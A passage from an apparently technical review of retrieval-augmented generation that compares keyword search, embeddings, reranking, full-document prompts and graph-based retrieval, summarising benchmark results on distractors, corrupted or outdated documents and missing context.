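These questions are about Wikipedia subjects, but a new drug name or an internal product code is likely to cause the same trouble if it wasn't in the model's training data. Code search offers some evidence, because the queries often contain exact function names. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), BM25 had an nDCG of 1.00 and an embedding model 0.33 for the query "simplify_regexp doesn't replace trailing groups". For "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", BM25 scored 0.00 and the embedding model 1.00. Embeddings led in almost every code collection when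 both methods used the same small chunks, but no embedding model kept a statistically significant lead once BM25 used its best chunk size.

Since each method finds passages that the other misses, many developers combine them. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to do this, uses only the positions in the two lists:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{60+\text{position in keyword list}}+\frac{1}{60+\text{position in vector list}}$$

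A passage ranked tenth on both lists scores 2/70, or about 0.029, while one ranked first on one list and missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. Fusion therefore favours passages that both methods rank moderately high, which can push down a top result from the better method. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports a case of this. On 1,000 general questions, the top-five hit rate was 10.5% for BM25, 16.3% for embeddings and 14.9% for the two combined. All three rates are low because the collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia.

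In *RAGSmith*, Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025) also found that extra components are not always worth adding. They searched automatically for the best of 46,080 possible retrieval systems in each of six subjects, including law and medicine. Vector retrieval was consistently among the strongest components, while the best reranker depended on the subject. The best systems beat a basic one by only 3.8% on average. However, the documents were Wikipedia articles, each on a different topic, which is much easier for embeddings than a collection of similar contracts.

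### Passages that only look like answers

A good retriever should rank a passage highly because it answers the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, varied other features of a passage while leaving the answer in place, and found four that raised its score:

- **Brevity.** One sentence identifying "Lost Verizon" as an episode of *The Simpsons* scores higher than the same sentence followed by the plot.
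- **Early mention.** A list of people called Won-yong scores higher for a question about the engineer Wonyong Sung if Sung's entry comes first.
- **Literal overlap.** For a question about "Seyhun", a passage with that spelling beats one about "Houshang Seyhoun", who is the same person.
- **Repetition.** A passage that repeats the name in the question scores higher than one that gives it once.

They then tested whether retrievers prefer a passage with these features to one that contains the answer. One question asks who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first passage is short, repeats the title and says only that the game got mixed reviews. The second names the publisher, Ubisoft, but in the middle of several sentences about a town in Nigeria. Of the eight retrievers tested on 250 such pairs, ReasonIR-8B chose the passage with the answer most often, at 8.0%, followed by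 the multi-vector model ColBERTv2 at 7.6%. The other six scored between 0.4% and 2.4%.

The test exaggerates the danger because few real documents mix a video game with a Nigerian town, but a fixed-length chunk can easily contain the end of one topic and the start of another. Chunks that cover a single topic, as well-edited lessons and guideline sections usually do, should be less vulnerable. Fayyaz and colleagues tested neither this nor whether a reranker would correct the order.

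Ordinary benchmarks can hide embedding retrievers' preference for early mentions. *SAGE* (2026) examined BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark on which embeddings beat BM25, and found that for 86.5% of the questions, the answer appeared in the first 512 tokens of at least one of the right documents. A model that takes in only the opening of a document therefore loses little on this benchmark. On *SAGE*'s own collection of scientific papers, which are about twice as long and have evidence scattered throughout, BM25 consistently did better than embeddings from large language models.

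### Questions that take reasoning to match

Suppose someone asks why a plant on a windowsill leans towards the glass. The best passage may explain how the hormone auxin makes cells on the shaded side of a stem grow longer, without mentioning windows or leaning. Matching words or topics helps little here, because finding the passage requires working out which principle applies.

BRIGHT is the standard test of retrieval that requires reasoning. It has 1,384 real queries, according to *QReason* (2026), and matching a query to the right document may require following a program's logic or recognising which theorem a problem depends on. Of the 12 parts listed in *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026), seven come from question-and-answer forums on subjects such as biology, economics and robotics, two are on coding and three are on mathematics.

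| Retriever | BRIGHT score (nDCG at 10, out of 100) |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.5 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 24.4 |
| RaDeR (7 billion parameters) | 25.5 |
| BGE-Reasoner-8B | 33.8 |

The first three scores are from *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) and the last is from *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), so the test conditions may differ slightly. The three models listed below BM25 all had special training for this kind of question, and the best of them scored 33.8, more than double BM25's score. That is still low. If every query had just one relevant document, a retriever that always ranked it seventh would score 33.3.

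Such training doesn't fix the other weaknesses. ReasonIR-8B scores well above BM25 on BRIGHT, but it picked the passage with the answer in only 8% of Fayyaz and colleagues' pairs. Wikum and colleagues found that the gains from training may not carry over to new questions. Embedding retrievers also handle queries about a writer's stance, intent or irony poorly. For example, a search for reviews that praise a film sarcastically will tend to find sincere praise.

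### Near-identical documents and detached chunks

Many companies use the same wording in every non-disclosure agreement and change only the names, dates and a few terms. The clause on returning confidential papers may therefore be identical in hundreds of contracts, with the parties named only on the first page. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched 362 such agreements with standard similarity retrieval. More than 95% of the chunks it returned came from the wrong agreement, compared with about 99.7% if chunks were chosen at random.

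This kind of error is hard to notice because the chunk is on the right subject and may even have the right wording. But a lawyer cannot rely on a clause from someone else's contract. Keyword search does little to prevent the error, since the contracts share most of their words.

Reuter and colleagues had a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters, and added the summary to the start of each chunk before embedding it. This reduced the share of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document in all four of their legal collections, although non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies remained difficult. They then worked with two legal experts on a more detailed instruction, which told the model to include what distinguishes one agreement from another, such as the parties and the definition of confidential information. The plain summaries gave better retrieval than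 the ones written with the experts' instruction.

The short headers that Yousuf and colleagues added to chunks of annual reports work in the same way, and some searches still returned nothing from the right report. Filtering by contract or company name would rule out such mix-ups, as the version filter did for software manuals, but it can also exclude something the user needed. How much that matters depends on the profession. Surveys cited by Verberne and colleagues found that legal researchers and recruiters care most about avoiding irrelevant results, while patent and medical searchers care most about missing nothing. Overlooking a trial in a medical review can lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

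Cutting a document into chunks also separates sentences from the headings that limit them. A guideline might say "Halve the starting dose" under the heading "Patients with kidney disease". If the heading ends up in another chunk, the sentence appears to apply to everyone. Chunks from a curriculum can lose the school year in the same way, and chunks from a legal handbook can lose the jurisdiction. In contracts, the missing information is often a definition from many pages earlier.

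*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) compared retrieved chunks with full text on questions that require calculating an amount from a credit card agreement. A language model got 75.5% of the answers right to within 0.2% when given the whole agreement, and 72.9% when given the eight best chunks. The retrieval system used both keyword search and embeddings, with fairly long chunks of 900 tokens and an overlap of 160 tokens. In most of the failed cases the researchers read, the chunks lacked some of the necessary terms. Supplying the full text avoids the small loss in accuracy, but only works when the relevant agreement is already known.

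### Ranking teaching resources by learning outcome

The tests so far depend on small details. Embeddings do better on a broader question teachers often have, which is whether a resource covers what their students should learn. *Embedding-Based Rankings of Educational Resources based on Learning Outcome Alignment* (Molavi Hajiagha, Moein and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this question, presented at LAK 2026, a learning analytics conference.

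For the first, they chose 53 topics in areas such as Python programming, first aid and time management, and collected the top 20 YouTube results for each. Two experts per topic, each with at least five years' teaching experience, accepted videos that fitted the intended learning outcomes. They rejected videos that were irrelevant, left out an outcome or strayed into other topics. The researchers did not always have the outcomes in writing, so they used the transcript of one accepted video as a stand-in and ranked the others by cosine similarity to it. They then took every pair of one accepted and one rejected video and counted how often the accepted one ranked higher:

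| Ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Voyage (voyage-large-2-instruct) | 79% |
| Google Gemini | 75% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 73% |
| YouTube's own order | 59% |
| Random order | 50% |

On average, the experts had accepted 68% of Voyage's top three videos, compared with 55% of YouTube's. Even with Voyage's ranking, about one in three of the top videos a teacher saw would be unsuitable.

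In the second experiment, six language models wrote 264 texts to meet learning outcomes that the experts had specified for 22 topics in Python and machine learning. Half the texts were brief, and half were for people with cognitive impairments. The experts accepted the 125 texts (47%) that both of them found suitable. Voyage ranked the texts by their similarity to an accepted video, without access to the experts' verdicts. In 83% of the pairs of one accepted and one rejected text, it ranked the accepted text higher.

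In the third experiment, 360 people with no programming background studied a text for ten minutes and then answered one multiple-choice question. A third of them had the text that Voyage ranked first for their topic, a third had the second and a third had the third. People with the top text did significantly better than those with the third-ranked one. The researchers ordered all 360 results and reported an average rank of 203 for the first group and 158 for the last. If each answer counted simply as right or wrong, every right answer would stand 180 places above every wrong one, so the gap in correct answers would be:

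$$\frac{203-158}{180}=0.25$$

A difference of 25 percentage points is large, but it depends on only 12 texts in each group and a single question per person.

These results are consistent with the failures above. Most of the candidates were on the right topic and differed in how much of it they covered, and a full transcript gave the model far more text to compare them with than a teacher's query such as "Year 4 fractions" would. The experiments did not compare resources with the wording of an official syllabus or test whether embeddings can separate material for one school year from material for the next. The embedding models were also several years old, so current ones may rank the videos better.

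## Experiments that change what the model is given

Tests of a retriever only produce a ranked list of passages, and a wrong passage does no harm if the language model doesn't use it. To measure the effect of passages on answers, researchers keep the model, question and instructions the same and change only the passages in the prompt. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly with one version of a document and 60 with another, the difference comes from the change in the document, apart from some random variation.

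### RAGStress

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) damaged a store of documents in controlled ways. They turned each of 14,042 questions from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, into a short reference article that gives the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku, an older language model, then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, covering four kinds of damage at three levels (subtle, moderate and obvious).

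In the "factual corruption" versions, the article names a plausible wrong option as the correct one. A "contradiction" keeps the right answer but adds a statement that another is correct. A "numeric typo" drops, adds or swaps a digit, so that 100 becomes 10 or 1,000, but keeps the right option's label. The paper describes "relevance poisoning" in two ways, as filler that replaces the content and as two or three off-topic sentences added to it. The results fit the second description much better, because models could still find the answer.

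All 182,546 articles went into one vector database, with labels for the kind and level of damage. For each question, a filter restricted the search to one version of the articles, such as the one with subtle contradictions, and the five closest articles went into the prompt. The index and the embedding model stayed the same throughout. The prompt contained no warning that the articles might be wrong. Five models answered 700 questions in each of 15 conditions, which included no articles, clean articles only and an unfiltered mix. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of damage.

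| Articles in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
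| Unfiltered mix | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

With clean articles, the small Llama model scored higher than any of the other models did from memory. When the articles contained a wrong answer, its score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and all five models did worse than with no articles. Off-topic sentences lowered scores by at most five points.

The level of damage made little difference, except for contradictions. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with moderate contradictions and about 56% with subtle or obvious ones. But the levels are only instructions the researchers gave Claude 3 Haiku, and no person checked whether the "obvious" errors were easier to notice.

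The clean scores are close to an upper limit because each article states the answer to the exact question, including the letter of the correct option. A clinical guideline or a lesson rarely does that. RAGStress also can't measure refusals, because its scoring program takes the first A, B, C or D in a response as the answer. This crude scoring may also help explain why Opus 4.6 did worse from memory than the older Sonnet 4.

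### What correcting the documents would gain

If a share *e* of questions bring up a wrong article and the rest bring up a clean one, the scores above give a rough estimate of overall accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-e)\times\text{score with clean articles}+e\times\text{score with wrong articles}$$

For Sonnet 4, the expected accuracy is 99.4 − 47.2*e*, where *e* is the share of questions that bring up a wrong article. If that share is 2%, correcting all of those articles would raise accuracy by about 0.9 points. At 20%, the gain would be 9.4 points. Above 27%, Sonnet 4 would do better with no articles.

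RAGStress therefore supports the claim that cleaner content lowers a given model's error rate, and it measures the effect of each wrong document. It doesn't give a value for *e* in a real store, because the researchers set *e* themselves. It also doesn't show that a particular team of reviewers could produce the clean version. The filter removed every damaged article because each was labelled, but a reviewer has to spot a plausible wrong dose among thousands of correct ones. The clean store also held an article for every question, whereas teachers and doctors often ask about things nobody has written up.

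The unfiltered mix is a little closer to a neglected content store. About 79% of the retrieved articles were damaged, but the models still answered between 74.7% and 95.0% of questions correctly, partly because half of the damaged versions still name the right option. When a sound article and a wrong one appear together, a model also has some chance of choosing between them.

### Near misses

Cuconasu and colleagues reported in 2024 that random passages did not make answers worse, while passages about the right subject that lacked the answer did. Such passages are harder to recognise as irrelevant than off-topic ones.

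Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this into a measurement. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\text{distracting effect}=1-p(\text{no response}\mid\text{question, passage})$$

They called a passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8 and a weak one if it scored below 0.2. They then placed each kind next to a passage that contained the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

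| Model | Correct passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

In one example, the question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The hard distractor mentions a popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* and says the belief is incorrect, but the small model Falcon 3 3B still gave that film as its answer. Oak's lessons also list common misconceptions next to their corrections, so a small model might make the same mistake with well-checked teaching material.

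Retrieval tends to select the most harmful passages, because a passage similar enough to the question to be retrieved can also mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, and that a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. A reranker may still be worth having, since it also moves correct passages up. Curation does not remove near misses, because in a store with fifty good fractions lessons, most are near misses for any particular request.

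*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions drawn from systematic reviews. Without any source, GPT-4o-mini answered 60.3% correctly and GPT-5 answered 67.8%. Both passed 90% when the prompt contained the abstract of the right review. With abstracts from a search of PubMed, the medical literature database, they reached 79.9% and 75.2%. As a rough estimate, imperfect selection therefore lowered accuracy by at least 10 points for GPT-4o-mini and 15 for GPT-5. Random abstracts lowered accuracy only slightly.

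### When the passage lacks the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes relevant context from sufficient context, which contains all the information needed for a definite answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question about which laboratory had the Room 404 that the "404" web error is supposedly named after. A passage explaining that the error means "page not found" is highly relevant but insufficient, while one that names CERN is sufficient whether or not the story is true.

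Ideally a model would decline to answer when the context is insufficient, but in Joren and colleagues' tests, adding retrieved text made models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. The smaller model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Forcing models to decline whenever the context was insufficient would also block correct answers, because the larger models still got 35% to 62% of those questions right. Some of those answers came from memory, and in other cases the passage filled a gap in what the model knew.

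Those models are now old, and a simple instruction can greatly reduce unsupported claims. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, wrote three-part questions on subjects such as British visas and supplied material that often covered only one or two of the parts. In one case, the material stated that migrants must pay the health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not whether healthcare is then free. Given only the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, although Llama also began to withhold 7% of the answers that the material did contain.

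The remaining errors were subtler, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat statement that the score needed is 6.5. An automatic judge found additions or exaggerations of this kind in 2% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, but a stronger judge found them in 17% and 19%. The study has only 30 cases, all by one person, so the exact rates are uncertain.

A similar instruction worked much less well in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026). Chen, Hua and Xiao told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and they refused up to 29.7% of the answerable ones. Model size is probably not the main reason for the difference from Mohammadi's results, since Qwen3-8B is about as large as Llama 3.1 8B and answered 61.3% of the unanswerable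 questions. The gaps were harder to notice than in Mohammadi's cases, where the material had nothing on a whole part of the question. For a question about when the director of *Parasite* was born, for example, the passages might name the director and mention the film's award but leave out the date of birth.

The search method can make it easier for a model to recognise that information is missing. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), researchers removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets and let a model search for itself. With hybrid search, it refused 76.7% of the questions and gave wrong, unsupported answers to 12.8%. With explicit logical queries on exact words, it refused 82.8% and gave wrong, unsupported answers to 8.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to repeated empty results, which they say are a clear sign that the information is missing,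 much like an unknown identifier in Oak's lookup tool.

Developers of commercial products have to choose what a system should do when its documents don't contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of three products whose documents had deliberate gaps. The systems answered anyway in 0% to 98% of cases, depending on the policy for such gaps.

### Outdated and contradictory passages

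A false or outdated passage still appears to answer the question, so the model has no missing evidence to detect. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and gave the passage to small models instructed to abstain if the evidence did not support a valid answer. The instruction worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

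When a model is given a single altered passage, its main clue to the error is its own memory, and an instruction to use only the documents removes that clue. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, gave two older models documents with false facts. GPT-4o-mini answered 0% of the questions correctly when the prompt restricted it to the documents, and 35% when the prompt let it combine them with its own knowledge. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 3% and 24%. So the instruction that stopped Mohammadi's models from filling gaps would probably also make them repeat more of a store's mistakes. Checking the content therefore matters most in systems whose developers insist on groundedness.

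Some documents are correct when experts write them but wrong a few years later. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, showed that outdated passages can overturn answers that a model gets right without retrieval. They then took 50 cases in which newer evidence had reversed an older recommendation. They gave each model the same old evidence, question and answer options twice, changing only the date of the question from when the evidence was still valid to when it no longer was.

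Dates alone had little effect on how the models used the evidence. If the text stated when the old evidence stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. A curated store would therefore benefit from recording when each passage expired as well as when it was issued, or from filtering out expired passages before the search.

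*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini models on 630 patient scenarios about recently updated guidance from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that medical editors keep up to date. Web search raised the share of fully acceptable treatment plans by 4.6 percentage points, but the models still did far worse than when the prompt included the updated guidance itself.

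### Stronger models

Models have generally become harder to mislead. In Amamou and colleagues' tests with a standard prompt, false documents cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 93% to 9%, while the newer GPT-4o-mini fell from 96% to 71%. Irrelevant documents also affected the newer model less. On questions that require combining several documents, GPT-3.5 dropped from 55% to 34% when 40% of the documents were noise, while GPT-4o-mini dropped only from 82% to 80%. In RAGStress, contradictions lowered Sonnet 4's score by 48 points and that of Opus 4.6, which came out nine months later, by about 10. Hard distractors lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score by 11 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 6.

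But more built-in knowledge does not by itself protect a model from wrong documents. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Opus 4.6 without any articles, yet factual corruption lowered its score by 70 points and Opus's by 25. The weight a model gives a document relative to its built-in knowledge seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it. RAGStress does not include the stronger models released later in 2026, which may be less affected by wrong documents.

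Resistance to the supplied text can also be a problem. If a guideline changed last month, a model that relies on its memory will give the old advice. Some researchers therefore alter textbooks to contradict a model's memory and check whether it follows the text. Opus 4.6 did use supplied text to correct its errors. With clean articles, it answered 99.7% of questions correctly, including nearly all of those it had got wrong from memory.

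### Whole documents in the prompt

Some models can now read about a million tokens at once, enough for several long books, so a developer could skip the search and supply everything. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* with the manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. GPT-5.4 mini and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano answered 162 safety questions, either with all three manuals in the prompt or with passages from a search. GPT-5 Pro compared their answers with expert-approved ones.

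| | All three manuals | Similarity retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average of both models | 73.1% | 65.4% |
| Tokens in the prompt | 247,754 | 8,399 |
| Cost per question | $0.118 | $0.0045 |
| Average time to answer | 4.7 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

Answers based on the full manuals were significantly more accurate than those based on retrieval, but each question cost 26 times as much. The difference in speed could be due to chance. In 52 of the 324 paired answers, only the full-manual version was right, and in 27 only the retrieval version was. Both accuracy figures are probably a little too low, because the judge sometimes marked a model wrong for correctly saying that the manuals did not contain the answer.

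Other comparisons suggest that the benefit depends on the model. *SagaScale* (2026) tested questions about full-length novels. GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which accept a million tokens, did better with the whole book than any model did with agentic retrieval. Accuracy fell with book length for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises similar findings from LaRA, a 2025 benchmark. Stronger models do better with the full text and weaker ones with retrieval, and the full text helps most with reasoning and comparison. Retrieval is more reliable when the model should refuse to answer.

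Bergamaschi and colleagues gave Gemini models curated medical text, either a complete BMJ Best Practice article on a condition or a condensed, structured excerpt. The excerpts consistently led to better answers. They cite earlier findings that models underuse details buried in long inputs and that related but irrelevant text distracts them. Both problems could arise with a full article, because most of its advice, though accurate, applies to other patients. In the earlier test with credit card agreements, however, the full text did slightly better, because the chunks sometimes lacked necessary terms.

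Large collections don't fit in a model's context window. The annual-report sections that Amin searched contain about 600 million characters, or roughly 150 million tokens, while GPT-5.5 accepts about 1.05 million. A system still has to choose which document to give the model, even if the model then reads all of it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest identifying the relevant machine or task first and loading only the matching parts of the manuals, which a label on each manual would make easy.

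## Benchmark comparisons of similarity retrieval and graph-structured stores

Similarity search scores each passage separately, so it can miss a passage that matters only because of its connection to another. A knowledge graph stores such connections, and researchers have often compared graph-based retrieval with plain similarity retrieval over the same documents. In most of these studies, a language model extracted the graph from the documents and no expert checked it. The results therefore show whether structure helps but provide little evidence about expert curation.

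### How GraphRAG builds and searches its graph

The best-known system is Microsoft's GraphRAG, whose name people now use for the whole approach. Amamou and colleagues and Chu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat to Structural*, describe how it prepares a collection:

1. Software cuts the documents into chunks.
2. A language model lists the entities in each chunk (people, places, concepts) and the relations between them, with a short description of each.
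3. The model summarises what it has extracted about each entity, and software joins the entities and relations into one graph.
4. The Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups of entities with many links among themselves, divides the graph into "communities" at several levels.
5. The model writes a summary of each community, using the summaries of small communities to write those of larger ones.

Suppose one chunk in a science textbook links evaporation to water vapour, and another links water vapour to condensation. The graph then connects evaporation to condensation, even if no chunk mentions both.

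GraphRAG's local mode is for questions about particular things. It still begins with a similarity search, which finds the entities whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It then collects those entities' links, the chunks they came from and the summaries of their communities, and the model answers from this material.

Global mode is for questions about a whole collection, such as the main themes of a book. The model works through the community summaries in batches, writes a partial answer from each batch and rates how useful that answer is. It then combines the most useful ones. It never returns to the original text, so any detail that the summaries left out is lost.

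Other systems use the graph only to choose passages, which the model then reads in their original wording. One of these, HippoRAG, ranks entities with personalised PageRank, a relative of the formula that Google developed for web pages. The entities in the question share a starting weight of 1, called the seed, and part of each entity's score spreads along its links:

$$\text{score}(v)=(1-d)\,\text{seed}(v)+d\sum_{u\text{ linked to }v}\frac{\text{score}(u)}{\text{number of links of }u}$$

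Here *d* is the share of the score that spreads. In the textbook example, suppose *d* is 0.5 and the question mentions only evaporation. Solving the three equations gives evaporation 7/12, water vapour 4/12 and condensation 1/12. A passage about condensation therefore gets a positive score, even though the word is not in the question.

### Tasks on which graphs help

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) created GraphRAG-Bench in *When to Use Graphs in RAG* to find out which questions benefit from a graph. Its 4,076 questions are about American cancer guidelines and little-known novels from before the twentieth century. The easiest ask for a single fact, such as the region of France where Mont St Michel is. Others require the model to connect several facts, summarise a character's role or retell an episode as a newspaper article.

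GPT-4o-mini answered the questions with each system. Three quarters of the accuracy score depends on how well the statements in an answer match those in a reference answer, and one quarter on how similar the embeddings of the two answers are, so a score of 60 doesn't mean 60% of the answers were right. In the table, plain retrieval includes a reranker, and HippoRAG2 is a later version of HippoRAG.

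| Task | Novels: plain | Novels: GraphRAG local | Novels: HippoRAG2 | Guidelines: plain | Guidelines: GraphRAG local | Guidelines: HippoRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 60.9 | 49.3 | 60.1 | 64.7 | 38.6 | 66.3 |
| Connecting facts | 42.9 | 50.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 47.0 | 62.0 |
| Summaries | 51.3 | 64.4 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 41.9 | 63.1 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 | 39.1 | 48.3 | 60.6 | 53.1 | 68.1 |

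Xiang and colleagues conclude that plain retrieval is good enough for single facts and that graphs help with harder tasks. The results from the novels support this, with HippoRAG2 gaining 10 to 13 points on the three harder tasks. The evidence from the guidelines, which are closer to the specialised text doctors need, is much weaker. HippoRAG2 gained three points on connecting facts but lost almost three on summaries, and GraphRAG's local mode did worse than plain retrieval on every task.

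The language model used to write the answers also affects the result. With the open model Qwen2.5-14B, GraphRAG's local mode scored 61.6 on connecting facts in the guidelines, compared with 56.0 for plain retrieval.

For creative writing, Xiang and colleagues also measured groundedness. On the guidelines, it was 37% with plain retrieval, 59% with HippoRAG2 and 79% with LightRAG, another graph system. LightRAG's lead may be partly due to the amount of text it fetches, since a claim counts as supported if any of that text supports it. LightRAG used about 100,000 tokens per question and plain retrieval fewer than 1,000. But HippoRAG2 used only about 70 tokens more than plain retrieval, so length can't explain its gain. On the novels, HippoRAG2 scored no higher on groundedness than plain retrieval.

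Graphs can take many tokens to build and search. GraphRAG used 655,000 tokens to index a 56,000-token novel, then about 40,000 tokens per question in local mode and 330,000 in global mode.

How the questions were written may favour graphs. GPT-4.1 first turned the texts into linked statements, then wrote questions from those statements. Each question about connecting facts had to draw on at least three of them. Real questions from doctors or teachers may not follow such chains of statements.

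Xiang and colleagues give weak evidence for their further claim that plain retrieval gets worse as a collection grows. The scores they report for plain retrieval on the smallest collection of novels are identical to those on the medical guidelines, which looks like a copying error. Between the medium and large collections, plain retrieval's scores for facts, reasoning and summaries barely changed.

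### Loose links and extraction errors

Graph-based retrieval can bring in more text unrelated to the question than plain retrieval does. Using the same medical guidelines, *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured context relevance, or how much of the retrieved text bears on the question. Plain retrieval scored 62.87%, while graph systems such as LightRAG and HippoRAG scored between 36.86% and 54.61%. However, the graph systems found somewhat more of the necessary evidence.

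Following links in a graph can lead to passages that are irrelevant to the query. Zhuang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a search on the effects of climate change that follows a weak link to passages about economic policy. Each further step multiplies the number of passages the search can reach. If every entity has ten links, two steps from one entity can reach about a hundred others.

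Some links are also false. A model may extract from the sentence "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" the relation that he did win it for relativity. Other relations don't fit into a simple link. If a character "reluctantly agreed" to go running with a friend, a link between the two names loses the reluctance. Because the model processes one passage at a time, it may also list computer vision, a field of AI, and unsupervised learning, a technique that the field uses, as the same kind of thing.

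Zhuang and colleagues' own system, LinearRAG, does not extract relations. A small program finds the names and terms in each sentence, and the graph records only which sentences and passages mention them. The language model later reads the relations in the original text. Building this graph uses no language-model tokens.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, LinearRAG answered 63.7% correctly, compared with 59.9% for HippoRAG and 43.0% for plain retrieval. On the medical guidelines, LinearRAG's lead over plain retrieval was much smaller, at 63.7% to 61.7%, and the other eight graph systems all scored below plain retrieval. These included HippoRAG2, at 60.8%, which had been slightly ahead on most of Xiang and colleagues' medical tasks. Its advantage on this kind of text seems too small to persist when the set-up changes.

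A graph-based system can retrieve more relevant text than plain retrieval, as HippoRAG2 did in Xiang and colleagues' tests for all four kinds of question about the novels. On the guidelines, GraphRAG's local mode retrieved less relevant text than plain retrieval, with context relevance below 6% for every kind of question. Relevance therefore depends heavily on how a system limits its search of the graph.

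### Questions about course texts

*Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Jain, Cui and Chen, 2025) compared the two approaches on material that students might read. Its dataset, EduScopeQA, has 3,176 questions on history, literature, science and computer science. Most (2,734) are specific questions that one paragraph can answer, such as which soil bacteria take part in denitrification. Another 309 cover a section of a text, and 133 are about broad themes.

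GPT-4.1-Mini answered each question using OpenAI's vector search, GraphRAG local and GraphRAG global. The much smaller GPT-4.1-Nano compared pairs of answers on four criteria, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives win rates for agreement with the reference answer, averaged over the four subjects. Ties count as half a win, so three equally good systems would each score 0.50.

| Questions | Vector search | GraphRAG local | GraphRAG global |
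|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| One section | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Broad themes | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Vector search did best on specific facts and global search on broader questions. The one clear exception was a subject in which global search also beat vector search on specific questions, by 0.685 to 0.324. The results table labels this subject science, but the discussion attributes other figures from the same columns to literature.

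The way the questions were written may explain part of this pattern. GPT-4.1 wrote the specific questions from single passages, which are what vector search retrieves. For the thematic questions, it summarised each text section by section, summarised the summaries where necessary, and wrote questions from the result. GraphRAG's global mode also answers from layers of summaries. A theme that appears in one set of summaries has a good chance of appearing in the other, so the test probably favours global search. Some of the thematic questions are also fairly narrow. One is about what the Whaleman's Chapel in *Moby-Dick* represents, and the chapel appears in only a few early chapters.

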